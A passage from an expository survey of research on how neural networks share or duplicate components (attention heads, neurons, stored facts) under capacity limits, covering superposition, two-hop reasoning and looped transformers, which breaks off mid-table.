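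The penalty may not be proportional to strength for weak operations either. *Phase Transitions in Attention* analyses the query-key product with a Bayesian method, which considers the whole range of weights that fit the data instead of a single best setting. In that analysis, the penalty on small singular values is quadratic. Two copies at half strength would then have half the total penalty of one full-strength copy, so the penalty would favour spreading a weak operation over several heads.

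### Backup heads and other redundancy

GPT-2 small has backup name movers, heads that fill in when other name movers are ablated. We would expect few such spares if training minimised the number of heads, but Wang and colleagues selected eight from the model's 144 heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one of them, head 6 in layer 10, puts 29% of its attention on the correct name in the intact model but contributes only 0.07 to that name's lead over the other name. Without the main name movers, its contribution triples to 0.21.

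*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation in other language models. When one attention layer was ablated, another made up for part of the loss, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the only reason for such compensation, although it may still explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

Llama-2 7B has redundant components as well as shared ones. Dutta and colleagues found several heads writing the same answer at the same step, some taking it from the question and others from text the model had already written. A model under strong pressure to save heads might do without some of these parallel routes. The model also still solved the puzzles with more than half its heads removed, but this result is harder to interpret because those heads may be needed for other kinds of text.

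Some apparent redundancy has causes other than spare heads. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), trace part of the compensation to LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream according to its size. Removing a head's output tends to make the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains, including whatever already supported the right answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces another part to heads with opposing effects in the intact model. In the Mary-and-John task, some heads lower the score of the name that the name movers promote, and they lower it less when the name movers are removed. The score then falls less than expected, although no other head has started to copy names.

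A defender of the efficiency explanation can reply that the remaining duplicates either are useful or use few parameters. They may be useful because they differ in ways that a single task doesn't reveal. In the intact GPT-2 small, only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy either, one mostly copies the repeated name from its first mention, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. These last four may have other functions and stand in for the name movers only because their operations are similar, which would make them examples of reuse.

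Duplicate heads may also add little burden. Weight decay penalises two half-strength copies only slightly more than one head, and in a network with idle heads the extra copy takes up no capacity that training needs. This makes redundancy compatible with the efficiency explanation but also weakens that explanation. If a second identical head adds so little burden that training leaves it in place, avoiding one saves equally little, and a defender has to rely on the greater burden of specialised heads. That burden is substantial only if weight decay is strong enough to influence which heads form, or if the network is short of capacity.

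## How sharing changes with a network's capacity

If a shortage of capacity makes networks share heads, two tasks that share heads in a small network should tend to use separate heads in a larger one. Researchers can test this in toy networks by keeping the tasks fixed and changing only the number of heads. Language models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, so comparisons between them are harder to interpret.

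### Two tasks with one to four heads

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained networks with a single attention layer and one to four heads. Each prompt gave 40 examples, each with six input numbers and two output numbers, and the network had to predict the two outputs for a new set of inputs. Predicting each output counts as one task. Each output was a weighted sum of four inputs plus noise. The coefficients changed with every prompt, so the network had to infer them from the examples. But the first output always depended on inputs 1 to 4 and the second on inputs 3 to 6, so the network could learn this pattern once and store it in its weights.

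A head in this network compares the new inputs with the inputs of each example, then averages the examples' outputs with more attention on the similar ones. Let ω be how strongly similarity affects the head's attention, and μ the factor by which the head multiplies its average. When ω is small, the head's contribution is roughly

μ · (mean output of the examples) + μω · (useful part)

The useful part reflects how the outputs vary with the inputs. The mean only adds error, and a single head can't remove it. A second head with −μ and −ω contributes the negative of the mean and the same useful part, so the mean cancels. Doing one task well therefore takes a pair of heads. Networks with two, three and four heads all learned this solution when trained on one task. In some runs with more than two heads, the weights of an extra head shrank almost to zero and it contributed nothing.

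With two tasks, what the network learned depended on how many heads it had:

| Heads | How the network divided the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | One head served both tasks, with slightly more attention to inputs 3 and 4, which matter to both |
| 2 | One pair served both tasks, again with slightly more attention to inputs 3 and 4 |
| 3 | All three heads served both tasks, in different proportions |
| 4 | Each task had its own pair, which ignored the inputs that don't matter to that task |

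The three-head network is the interesting case, because it has too few heads for two separate pairs but still manages to keep the tasks apart. The table below gives a simplified solution with the same structure, using numbers chosen for illustration. The first three columns of numbers show how strongly each head's attention depends on a group of inputs, and the last two show how strongly the head writes to each output. (A real network would use weaker attention and stronger writing, with the same products.)

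| Head | Inputs 1–2 | Inputs 3–4 | Inputs 5–6 | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1 | 1 |

Each head contributes to the effect of inputs 5 and 6 on output 1 by its number for those inputs times its number for output 1. The contributions add up to 1/3 + 0 − 1/3 = 0, so these irrelevant inputs cancel. For inputs 1 and 2 the sum is 0 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, and for inputs 3 and 4 it is also 1. Output 2 works the same way, except that inputs 1 and 2 cancel. The numbers in each output column add up to zero, which removes the unwanted mean. Head 3 acts as a negative head for the first task and a positive head for the second, and He, Pan and colleagues found a head with this double role in their trained network.

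Since only the number of heads changed, the experiment is good evidence that a shortage of heads can cause sharing. It also shows that training doesn't always use as few heads as it could. The four-head network gave each task its own pair, even though the three-head solution is about as accurate.

The same algebra suggests that a network needs at least N + 1 heads to keep N tasks apart if they depend on sufficiently different sets of inputs, compared with 2N if each task has its own pair. Ten tasks would need at least 11 heads instead of 20. The researchers expect some form of superposition whenever the number of heads is between 2 and 2N, but they tested only two tasks and found that the three-head pattern varied from run to run.

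Sharing depends on more than the number of heads. In the network studied by He, Pan and colleagues, two heads shared both tasks. They discuss earlier work by Chen, Sheen and others, who also gave a network as many heads as tasks but found that each head learned its own task. The earlier tasks used entirely separate inputs, and the researchers chose the starting weights specially, so either difference could explain why the heads didn't share tasks.

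The result also may not apply to reasoning steps, for two reasons. First, the network had to produce both outputs at the same position, where each head has only one set of attention weights, while reasoning steps occur at different positions. Second, the two tasks needed attention to different inputs. If both outputs had depended on the same four inputs, a single pair of heads could have served both tasks without any loss, because each head can write with a different strength to each output. Using extra heads to separate the tasks would then have had no benefit. The same may be true of a head that copies words for two reasoning steps, in which case we shouldn't expect spare capacity to end the sharing.

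### Why rare features share dimensions

The idea that networks pack several features into one component when they run out of room goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog", and a network stores it as a direction in its vectors. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles. If a network stores more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading one feature also picks up part of another, which is called interference.

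Rare features can share a dimension because they seldom occur together. Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, are never negative and share one dimension. The network can store the single number h = f₁ − f₂, then read f₁ as h when h is positive and f₂ as −h when h is negative. This works unless both features are present. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, a feature that is present is misread only about 1% of the time. The method needs a nonlinear readout. For two sparse features in one dimension, every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026).

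Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out which features should share. They define the capacity that a network gives to feature i as a fraction of a dimension:

C_i = (w_i · w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where w_i is the vector that represents the feature. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. The two features in the example above have 1/2 each. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so features compete for them.

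In their toy task, a network has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with fewer neurons than features. The best allocation works like a price. Let v_i be the importance of feature i in the sum, and k the kurtosis of the features, a statistic that is high when features are mostly absent and occasionally large. There is then a price λ, which depends on how scarce the dimensions are, such that

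- a feature gets its own dimension if v_i is above λ,
- it shares dimensions if v_i is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ,
- the network ignores it if v_i is lower still.

A feature that is present 10% of the time, and follows a bell curve when present, has a kurtosis of 30. At that kurtosis, features share dimensions if their importance is between about 7% and 100% of the level at which a feature gets a whole dimension. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, no features share, and each gets a whole dimension or nothing. So sharing in this model requires rare features as well as scarce capacity, because when features are common, the harm from interference outweighs the benefit of sharing.

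For a fixed set of features, more capacity leads to less sharing. Six equally important features get half a dimension each in a network with three neurons, and one dimension each in a network with six. But a language model doesn't have a fixed set of features to learn. As dimensions become more plentiful, a feature doesn't need to be as useful to get space, so features that used to share get their own dimensions, while features that the network used to ignore begin to share.

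The overall amount of sharing can stay constant even as more features get their own dimensions. Suppose the most important feature has importance 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, and the features have a kurtosis of 30. The features ranked up to 1/λ get their own dimensions, and those ranked from there to 14.5/λ share dimensions. That is 13.5 shared features for every unshared one, whatever the value of λ, as long as there are enough features. Comparing the average amount of sharing in large and small models is therefore a poor test of the scarcity account. A better test is whether particular features or tasks separate as models grow.

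The toy models also cover only packing, not the use of one operation for several purposes. And storing features takes less room than computing with them. Shi, Li and colleagues describe families of sparse logical tasks for which a network that can compute any task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. Estimates of how many features fit into a vector therefore don't directly apply to how many operations fit into a head.

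### A limit for unrelated tasks

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, gives a more general bound. Suppose a network does T tasks on the same input, using one shared representation Z that can hold at most C bits of information about that input. If Y_t is the correct answer to task t, then

Σ_t I(Z; Y_t) ≤ C + TC(Y₁, …, Y_T)

The left side adds up how many bits Z carries about each answer. The last term, called total correlation, measures how much the answers have in common. It is the sum of the entropies of the individual answers minus the entropy of all the answers together, and it is zero when the answers are independent.

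If a network must learn ten yes-or-no tasks, each with evenly split answers, it needs at least 10 bits to get them all right when the answers are independent, because their total correlation is zero. If all ten tasks always have the same answer, the total correlation is 10 − 1 = 9, and the lower bound falls to 1 bit. Sharing saves capacity only to the extent that the answers are related, so capacity must grow in proportion to the number of unrelated tasks or some tasks will get worse. Khan also reports experiments with LoRA, a method that adapts a frozen model by adding small trainable matrices. Sharing these matrices among groups of related tasks worked better than sharing them among random groups of the same size.

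Superposition, where unrelated features share dimensions with little interference, is compatible with this bound because rare features carry little information. A yes-or-no feature that is present 1% of the time has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so a thousand independent features of this kind need only about 81 bits. They can fit into far fewer than a thousand dimensions without breaking the bound.

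The bound is less informative about attention heads, because it limits how much one vector can hold about one input, and each reasoning step has its own vector. A copying head can also serve steps with unrelated answers, so parameter savings depend on how much the operations have in common, whereas Khan measures what the answers have in common.

### A penalty that separates tasks

Engineers can also make parameters scarce without shrinking the network, by penalising the weights it uses. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) did this with an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. Their network computed five functions of two seven-digit binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). It had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and a separate group of outputs for each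 function, but nothing in its design assigned hidden neurons to functions.

After training, the researchers switched off one weight at a time and measured the effect on each function. For each function, they then kept only the most important weights, up to a quarter of each layer. With the penalty, these subnetworks kept most of their accuracy on their own function and did worse on the rest. Weights in the early layers tended to matter to several functions, and those in the later layers to fewer.

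The researchers also scored how far each weight's importance was concentrated on a single function. Without a penalty, the median scores at the end of training were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three hidden layers. With a penalty five times the basic strength, the score in the deepest layer rose from 0.52 early in training to 0.88 at the end. The first layer remained much less specialised. Shi, Ouyang and Qian suggest that early layers extract properties of the inputs that several functions need, and that later layers turn these into forms that are easier to separate.

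The functions shared fewer of the important weights in the deep layers, even though the penalty applied to every weight. A simple version of the efficiency argument doesn't easily explain this, since it suggests that the network should merge functions wherever it can. The functions probably separate in the deep layers because they need different computations there. Connections between them are then extra weights, and a penalty on weights removes those first. Pressure to save parameters can therefore produce sharing in one part of a network and separation in another.

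The researchers used the function a(a + b), an addition followed by a multiplication, to test whether the parts could work together. They fed the addition subnetwork's answer and the original a into the multiplication subnetwork, and obtained a(a + b) without further training. At the two highest penalties they report for this test, the combination did at least as well as the full network. But the network couldn't have done this by itself, because it processes its input in a single pass and both subnetworks extend to its output layer, so one can't feed the other unless someone connects them.

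The ordinary penalty on squared weights (L2), which is close to the weight decay used for language models, had a much smaller effect, leaving larger subnetworks and less specialisation in the deeper layers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers multiplied both penalties by the same factor. A weight of 0.05 adds 0.05 to the L1 penalty but only 0.0025 to the L2 penalty, so the L2 penalty may simply have been weaker. Even so, an L2 penalty rarely pushes weights all the way to zero, so weight decay may not organise a language model the way the L1 penalty organised this network.

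### Less mixing in real neurons

Superposition was an attractive theory partly because it explained polysemantic neurons, such as one in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread much of this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were understandable. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but made architectural changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. Almost all the neurons in the last layer then became easy to interpret, so a shortage of neurons can't have been the main reason they were hard to interpret before.

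Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts but did not combine unrelated things. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. The scarcity account predicts that related uses will share a neuron when neurons are few and separate when there are more. This kind of sharing is also closer to the sharing between reasoning steps than superposition is, since a general car neuron is more like a general copying head than like a neuron for cats and cars.

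Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.) These figures come from a preliminary audit and depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay's argument a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center believes researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

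*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's research fellowship, supports part of the argument. It examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model write "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron seems to have two unrelated functions, but it has the same effect on the output in both contexts.

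Superposition isn't needed to explain this kind of reuse. The model has one way of adding "John" and uses it wherever the name is needed, which saves a neuron without causing interference. However, these findings concern neurons in MLP blocks. Attention heads are much larger units, and the evidence that many of them perform several functions comes from different methods.

### Language models of different sizes

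Among studies of reasoning, *A Implies B* most directly compares a smaller and a larger model from the same series. Hong and colleagues found the same four families of heads in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. The larger model also has heads that respond to the logical operator ("and" or "or"), which seem to be absent or unimportant in the smaller one. Its circuit is also slightly more parallel and less sequential. Hong and colleagues treat these differences as qualifying the earlier finding by Tigges and others that circuits stay much the same as models grow.

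We would expect the larger model to have extra heads for a separate job if it had more room to specialise. But the researchers could only partly analyse this model because of the computing power required, and they studied Gemma-2-27B on both versions of the problem but Gemma-2-9B only on the version with "or". Heads that distinguish "and" from "or" are easier to find when the problems contain both. The researchers also did not show that the smaller model does the same job with heads it uses for something else, so the larger model's extra heads may not replace any sharing in the smaller one.

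*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable, but its sparsity figures come from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the forum user inneratom-ai extended the sparsity test to 23 open models. For each token, the test keeps the most active neurons, sets the others to zero and measures how many must be kept to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%.

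| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token, smallest model | Neurons needed per token, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 | 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 | 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 | 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 | 170,000 |

The number of neurons needed rises with model size in all four families, but their share of the total falls. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons for an average token, so it needs an average neuron for 37.9% of tokens. In the largest, both figures are 21.5%. Individual neurons thus seem to have narrower uses in larger models, which fits the scarcity account. But the test doesn't show whether two particular tasks use the same neurons. A drop in measured overlap from small to large models could also reflect only a drop in chance overlap. If each token used a random set of neurons,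 two tokens would share 37.9% of their neurons in the smallest model and 21.5% in the largest.

The clearest result in the opposite direction comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. Features here are patterns extracted from the model's activations. When researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active, and the model then expressed the answer in the language of the question.

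The scarcity account predicts the opposite. A small model benefits most from representing smallness once instead of separately in English, French and Chinese. A larger model has more room for separate versions, so it should share less, or at least not twice as much. Under the theory of superposition, a larger model may fill its extra room with rarer features that share dimensions with one another, but that doesn't explain why it would merge the features for a common concept across languages.

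The figure should be read with some caution. It compares only two models, and the larger one may simply know the other languages better, since a model can't share a concept between two languages if it has barely learned one of them. The features found also depend on how well the extraction works for each model. Two languages can also have features in common without using the same weights at every stage. Still, if sharing between languages does increase with size, a shortage of capacity can't be the main cause of that sharing.

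The versions of the efficiency argument that rely on small weights or short descriptions fit the increase in sharing more easily. They predict that sharing will continue in a larger network, though not necessarily that it will grow. The extra computation that sharing requires may explain the growth. A common feature for smallness is useful only if the model can convert words from each language into it and convert the result back. A small model may lack the layers or neurons for these conversions and rely on direct associations within each language instead. A larger model may have room for the conversions, and every further language it learns well increases the saving from sharing.

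On this view, greater capacity has two opposing effects on sharing, because it leaves more room for duplicates but also makes the mechanisms for sharing easier to build. Sharing could rise with size at first and fall later, so the result of comparing two models would depend on their sizes. This makes the account hard to refute with existing data. The scarcity prediction applies to the same pair of reasoning steps in models of several sizes trained on the same text, and none of these comparisons examines that case.

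## Steps that need the same component at different depths

If networks share components because capacity is scarce, they should share most where a duplicate would take up the most capacity. The largest duplicate a language model could need is probably a second copy of the facts it has learned. An ordinary transformer can't avoid that duplicate by sharing, because it runs its layers only once, in order, to produce each token.

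A component in layer 5 reads the residual stream as it enters that layer. It reads the stream at its own position, and if it is an attention head, it can also read earlier positions. If the network completes an intermediate result in layer 9, the components in layers 1 to 9 can't use it at that position or any later one. A second step that depends on the result needs components in layer 10 or above, even if the step requires the same operation that layer 5 already performed.

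### Two lookups in one pass

Researchers study this limit with two-hop questions, which chain two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find that John Lennon performed the song, and then that his wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon is called the bridge entity because he is the answer to the first lookup and the starting point of the second.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) located the two lookups in six models. They inserted vectors from the two-hop prompt into a second prompt that makes a model describe what a vector represents. When Llama-2 7B answered correctly and the method could decode the vectors, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9, at the end of the song's name, and the final answer appeared around layer 16, at the end of the prompt.

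The researchers then examined questions that a model got wrong even though it gave both facts correctly when asked for them separately. They suspected that the later layers sometimes lack the second fact, while the earlier layers have it. To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, ran the prompt again and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

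Those figures are generous because the researchers counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has almost 500 such pairs, so luck may account for some of the successes. Back-patching also gives the model extra layers of computation, which could help even if the later layers do store the fact.

The same limit applies to operations on text in the prompt. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with three layers and one head per layer on prompts that list pairs such as A→B and B→C, mixed with pairs from other chains. Given A at the end, the correct answer is C. The first layer marks the second item in each pair with the first. In the second layer, the last token attends to the item marked A and copies B. In the third, it attends to the item marked B and copies C.

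The second and third layers therefore do the same kind of search with separate weights. This method needs k + 1 layers for a chain of k hops. Theorists have constructed a method that needs only about log k layers, but the network didn't learn it.

### Three ways to store the facts

A duplicate search head takes few parameters, but duplicate facts can take many more. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) investigated whether transformers store duplicate facts. They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people for each dataset. Each person had 17 randomly chosen relations to other people, such as a mother, a boss and a best friend, and four other properties, such as a birth city. They trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on one-hop questions (who is Bob's boss?) and two-hop questions (who is Bob's boss's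 best friend?).

A network could answer the two-hop questions in three ways. It could store one lookup function f and apply it twice, as f(f(Bob, boss), best friend). It could store the facts in two places and compute f₂(f₁(Bob, boss), best friend), with f₂ in later layers than f₁. Or it could memorise the answer to every two-hop question separately. With N people and R relations, naming one person takes log₂ N bits, so the schemes need

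- N · R · log₂ N bits for one lookup function,
- 2 · N · R · log₂ N bits for two copies,
- N · R² · log₂ N bits for memorised answers.

For 1,000 people and 17 relations, log₂ N is 9.97. The table counts only relations, not the other properties or the people's names. The last column assumes a network can store 2 bits per parameter.

| Scheme | Bits | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| One lookup function, applied twice | 169,000 | 85,000 |
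| Two stored copies | 339,000 | 169,000 |
| Every answer memorised | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

The researchers used these differences to infer the scheme from a model's accuracy. Suppose a network with 169,000 parameters is barely large enough to answer every question. With one lookup function, it would store only 1 bit per parameter, half of what it could hold. With two copies of the function, it would store 2 bits. Memorising every answer would require 17 bits per parameter, far more than researchers have ever measured.

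When the networks did not write out intermediate steps, the results fitted two copies much better than either alternative. Assuming two copies, the amount stored rose to almost 2 bits per parameter as the networks grew, then levelled off once they had learned nearly everything. When the networks wrote out the intermediate person first, a method known as chain of thought, they learned more than they could have while storing two copies, and their capacity approached the figure for one copy.

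The schemes also differ in which new questions a network can answer. Memorised answers don't help with new questions. With two copies, a network can combine facts in new ways, but only if it has seen the first fact as a first hop and the second as a second hop. With one lookup function, it only needs to have learned each fact in some kind of question. Without written steps, the networks answered new combinations but failed whenever the researchers had kept part of either hop out of that position in the two-hop training questions. This is the pattern two copies would produce.

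The researchers also trained classifiers to recover the bridge person from the networks' internal vectors, but the classifiers did no better on networks that generalised than on networks that had memorised. The case for two copies therefore rests on indirect measurements of what the networks can store and which questions they can answer.

### Where the 2 bits come from

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, arrived at 2 bits per parameter by training models of many sizes on invented biographies. Because they chose the facts at random, they could calculate how much information the biographies contain. A birth city drawn from 200 cities takes log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, and a birth date drawn from 67,200 dates takes 16. They took the total, subtracted the information that a trained model failed to predict, and divided the result by the number of parameters.

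The capacity was close to 2 bits per parameter for different depths, widths and designs, including models without MLP blocks. Reaching it required about 1,000 exposures to each fact in training, and with 100 exposures it fell to 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each didn't reduce the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The estimated number of bits per parameter varies with the set-up. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated 3.6 from random data, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4. Johnston and colleagues measured only 1.6 in their one-hop models, though earlier runs with four relations and a different way of setting up the weights had come closer to 2.

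The lower figure doesn't change which scheme fits best, since the schemes differ by a factor of two or more, but it does make the fit less exact. If these networks can hold only 1.6 bits per parameter, then a network that seems to store nearly 2 bits per parameter when every fact is counted twice has room for only about 1.6 copies of each fact on average. Some facts might be stored only once, or the method for converting errors into bits might be slightly off, which Johnston and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

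At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. If it had to store every fact at two depths, the second copies would take up half its parameters, or 3.5 billion. A duplicate attention head in Llama-2 7B takes up 2.1 million parameters. Avoiding second copies of facts could therefore save far more parameters than avoiding duplicate heads, though few facts may need a second copy.

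### Networks that stay with the wasteful solution

In one experiment, Johnston and colleagues' networks got stuck using the scheme that needs the most parameters of the three. The researchers had reduced the number of relations from 17 to 4 but still gave the networks ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. With four relations, there are only four times as many distinct two-hop questions as one-hop questions, so each two-hop question came up 2.5 times as often as each one-hop question. With 17 relations, each two-hop question had come up only 0.6 times as often.

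The networks trained on four relations did barely better than guessing on one-hop questions. They answered no held-out two-hop questions, and their capacity matched that of networks that memorise each answer separately. For 1,000 people, memorising every answer takes about 159,000 bits, while storing two copies of the facts takes 80,000, so these networks could have answered many more questions by composing the facts.

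Johnston and colleagues suggest that the networks first memorised two-hop answers, because that lowered the loss fastest, and continued until they had no capacity left. To learn the one-hop facts, the networks would then have had to give up memorised answers, which would have raised the loss before it could fall. If this is right, limited capacity made the parameter-efficient solution harder to reach here, because a network with spare capacity could have learned the one-hop facts without giving up any memorised answers.

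Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, also found that the order of learning matters, in a task where small networks did better. They trained two-layer transformers to divide numbers modulo a prime, which a network can do either by memorising examples or by learning a general rule. Their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Many networks with more than enough capacity to memorise the training set learned the rule without memorising the set first.

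What predicted the outcome was which process was faster. Song and Ye timed memorisation separately, on random answers that no rule can predict, and found that it took about

12 · e^(11.1 f) passes through the data,

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. That is about 37 passes if they would fill a tenth of the network, and 3,100 if they would fill half. Small networks therefore memorise so slowly that they find the rule first, while larger networks memorise first and may learn the rule later. The size at which this changed was close to the size at which the two times were equal, though not exactly the same.

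In both experiments, capacity influences which solution the network learns by changing the speed and order of learning. This can favour the economical solution, as in modular division, or prevent it, as in the questions with four relations.

### Running the same layers twice

Engineers can remove the depth limit by making a network run the same layers more than once. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary eight-layer transformer with one whose top four layers use the same weights as its bottom four. Both networks learned 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities and practised two-hop questions that left out 5% of those facts. The table shows their accuracy on new two-hop questions, grouped by which of the two facts they had practised combining.

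| First fact practised | Second fact practised | Separate layers | Tied layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100% | 100% |
| no | yes | over 80% | 97% |
| yes | no | about 0% | 97% |
| no | no | about 0% | 84% |

(An appendix gives lower figures for the tied network, 80% in the second row and 60% in the last.)

In networks with separate layers, training on single facts taught the lower layers to look up an answer but taught the upper layers only to pass it on to the output. Two-hop questions also required the upper layers to look up the second fact, which they could do only for facts they had practised. Tying the layers let the second hop use everything the lower layers had learned. On questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, tied networks scored 62% to 79% when the second fact had not been practised as a second hop.

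The second row differs from Johnston and colleagues' results, since their networks also failed when the first fact was unpractised. The network performs the first hop in its lower layers, where it also looks up single facts, so one copy could serve both purposes. Zhang and colleagues saw the ability to handle an unpractised first fact emerge only late in training. Johnston and colleagues' smaller networks, which were close to their capacity limits, may never have reached that stage.

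In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the layers separate and gave the upper ones extra training on the unpractised facts, presented as internal vectors instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had been failing. The upper layers had lacked the facts, and a network can supply them either by storing a second copy or by sharing weights.

Sharing layers has a benefit beyond added depth. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly. Their block had four layers and ran two, four or eight times. The network that ran it twice learned to combine facts it had not practised combining. An ordinary network with eight separate layers never learned to do this, though it used the same amount of computation.

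Even the looped network took time to start using the shared lookup. A version with four runs first memorised the training answers, then learned to combine practised facts, and only much later combined unpractised ones. Memorising took on the order of 100 passes through the data, and the last stage took on the order of 10,000.

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, provide causal evidence that looped networks work through a chain of lookups. In networks of the same design, on chains of up to 13 facts, the intermediate entities became readable in the order of the chain. When they replaced the part of a vector that represents the current entity with the corresponding part from another chain, in a network with six runs, the later entities and the final answer changed to match. When the replacement represented the same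 entity, reached through a different relation, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases. The later lookups therefore depend on which entity the network has reached, and hardly at all on the relation that led to it.

These networks may still contain some duplicates. One of them solved most chains of 12 facts by running its four-layer block six times, an average of two facts per run. Since each lookup depends on the one before, the block probably stores many facts at two depths, unless it has another way to combine them.

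### The result has to be in a usable form

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) report results that conflict with the idea that the order of the layers is the only problem. If it were, they argue, ordinary models should answer many two-hop questions by luck, because the second fact would be in a later layer than the first about half the time. They taught Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models invented facts about who is married to whom and where the spouses were born. All four could recall the individual facts, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of someone's spouse immediately.

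The researchers then forced Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones. Its answers remained close to chance. But accuracy rose to about 20% when the second fact was a real one that the model had learned in its original training. Balesni and colleagues don't explain this difference. They suggest that the task is generally difficult because a model learns to represent a bridge entity as an output when it learns the first fact and as an input when it learns the second, and the two representations may not match.

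Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, found such a mismatch in a looped transformer. Their network learned facts about two separate groups of 500 entities, but practised two-hop questions only on the first group. It then answered 71.1% of new questions about the first group and only 8.3% about the second. After the first run, it could already predict the bridge entity with a probability of almost 1 in both groups. But the vector that it passed to the second run only weakly resembled the one that normally represents that entity at the input, with cosine similarities of 0.33 and 0.27. (Identical directions would give 1.)

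The researchers mixed this vector about equally with the input vector of the entity that the network itself rated most likely. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% in both groups without further training. The shared layers could already do the second lookup, but only from a vector in the right form.

This adds a condition to the efficiency argument. To reuse a component, a network needs access to it and must convert the intermediate result into a form the component can process. Tying the layers in Zhang and colleagues' network seems to have achieved both, since the similarity between the bridge entity's vector in layer 5 and its vector in layer 1 rose from about zero to 0.81. In Fu and colleagues' network, sharing alone did not achieve both.

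### What looping saves

Looping doesn't let a network store more facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the biography experiment with ordinary and looped models, and both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter. The looped models were better at using what they stored. On questions that chain three facts, they needed fewer training examples than ordinary models, including one with the same total depth.

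The same study tested models on nested arithmetic modulo 23, which requires few facts but many steps. All the models in the table run 12 layers in total and differ in how many of those layers have their own weights.

| Separate layers | Runs | Accuracy, up to 10 operations | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
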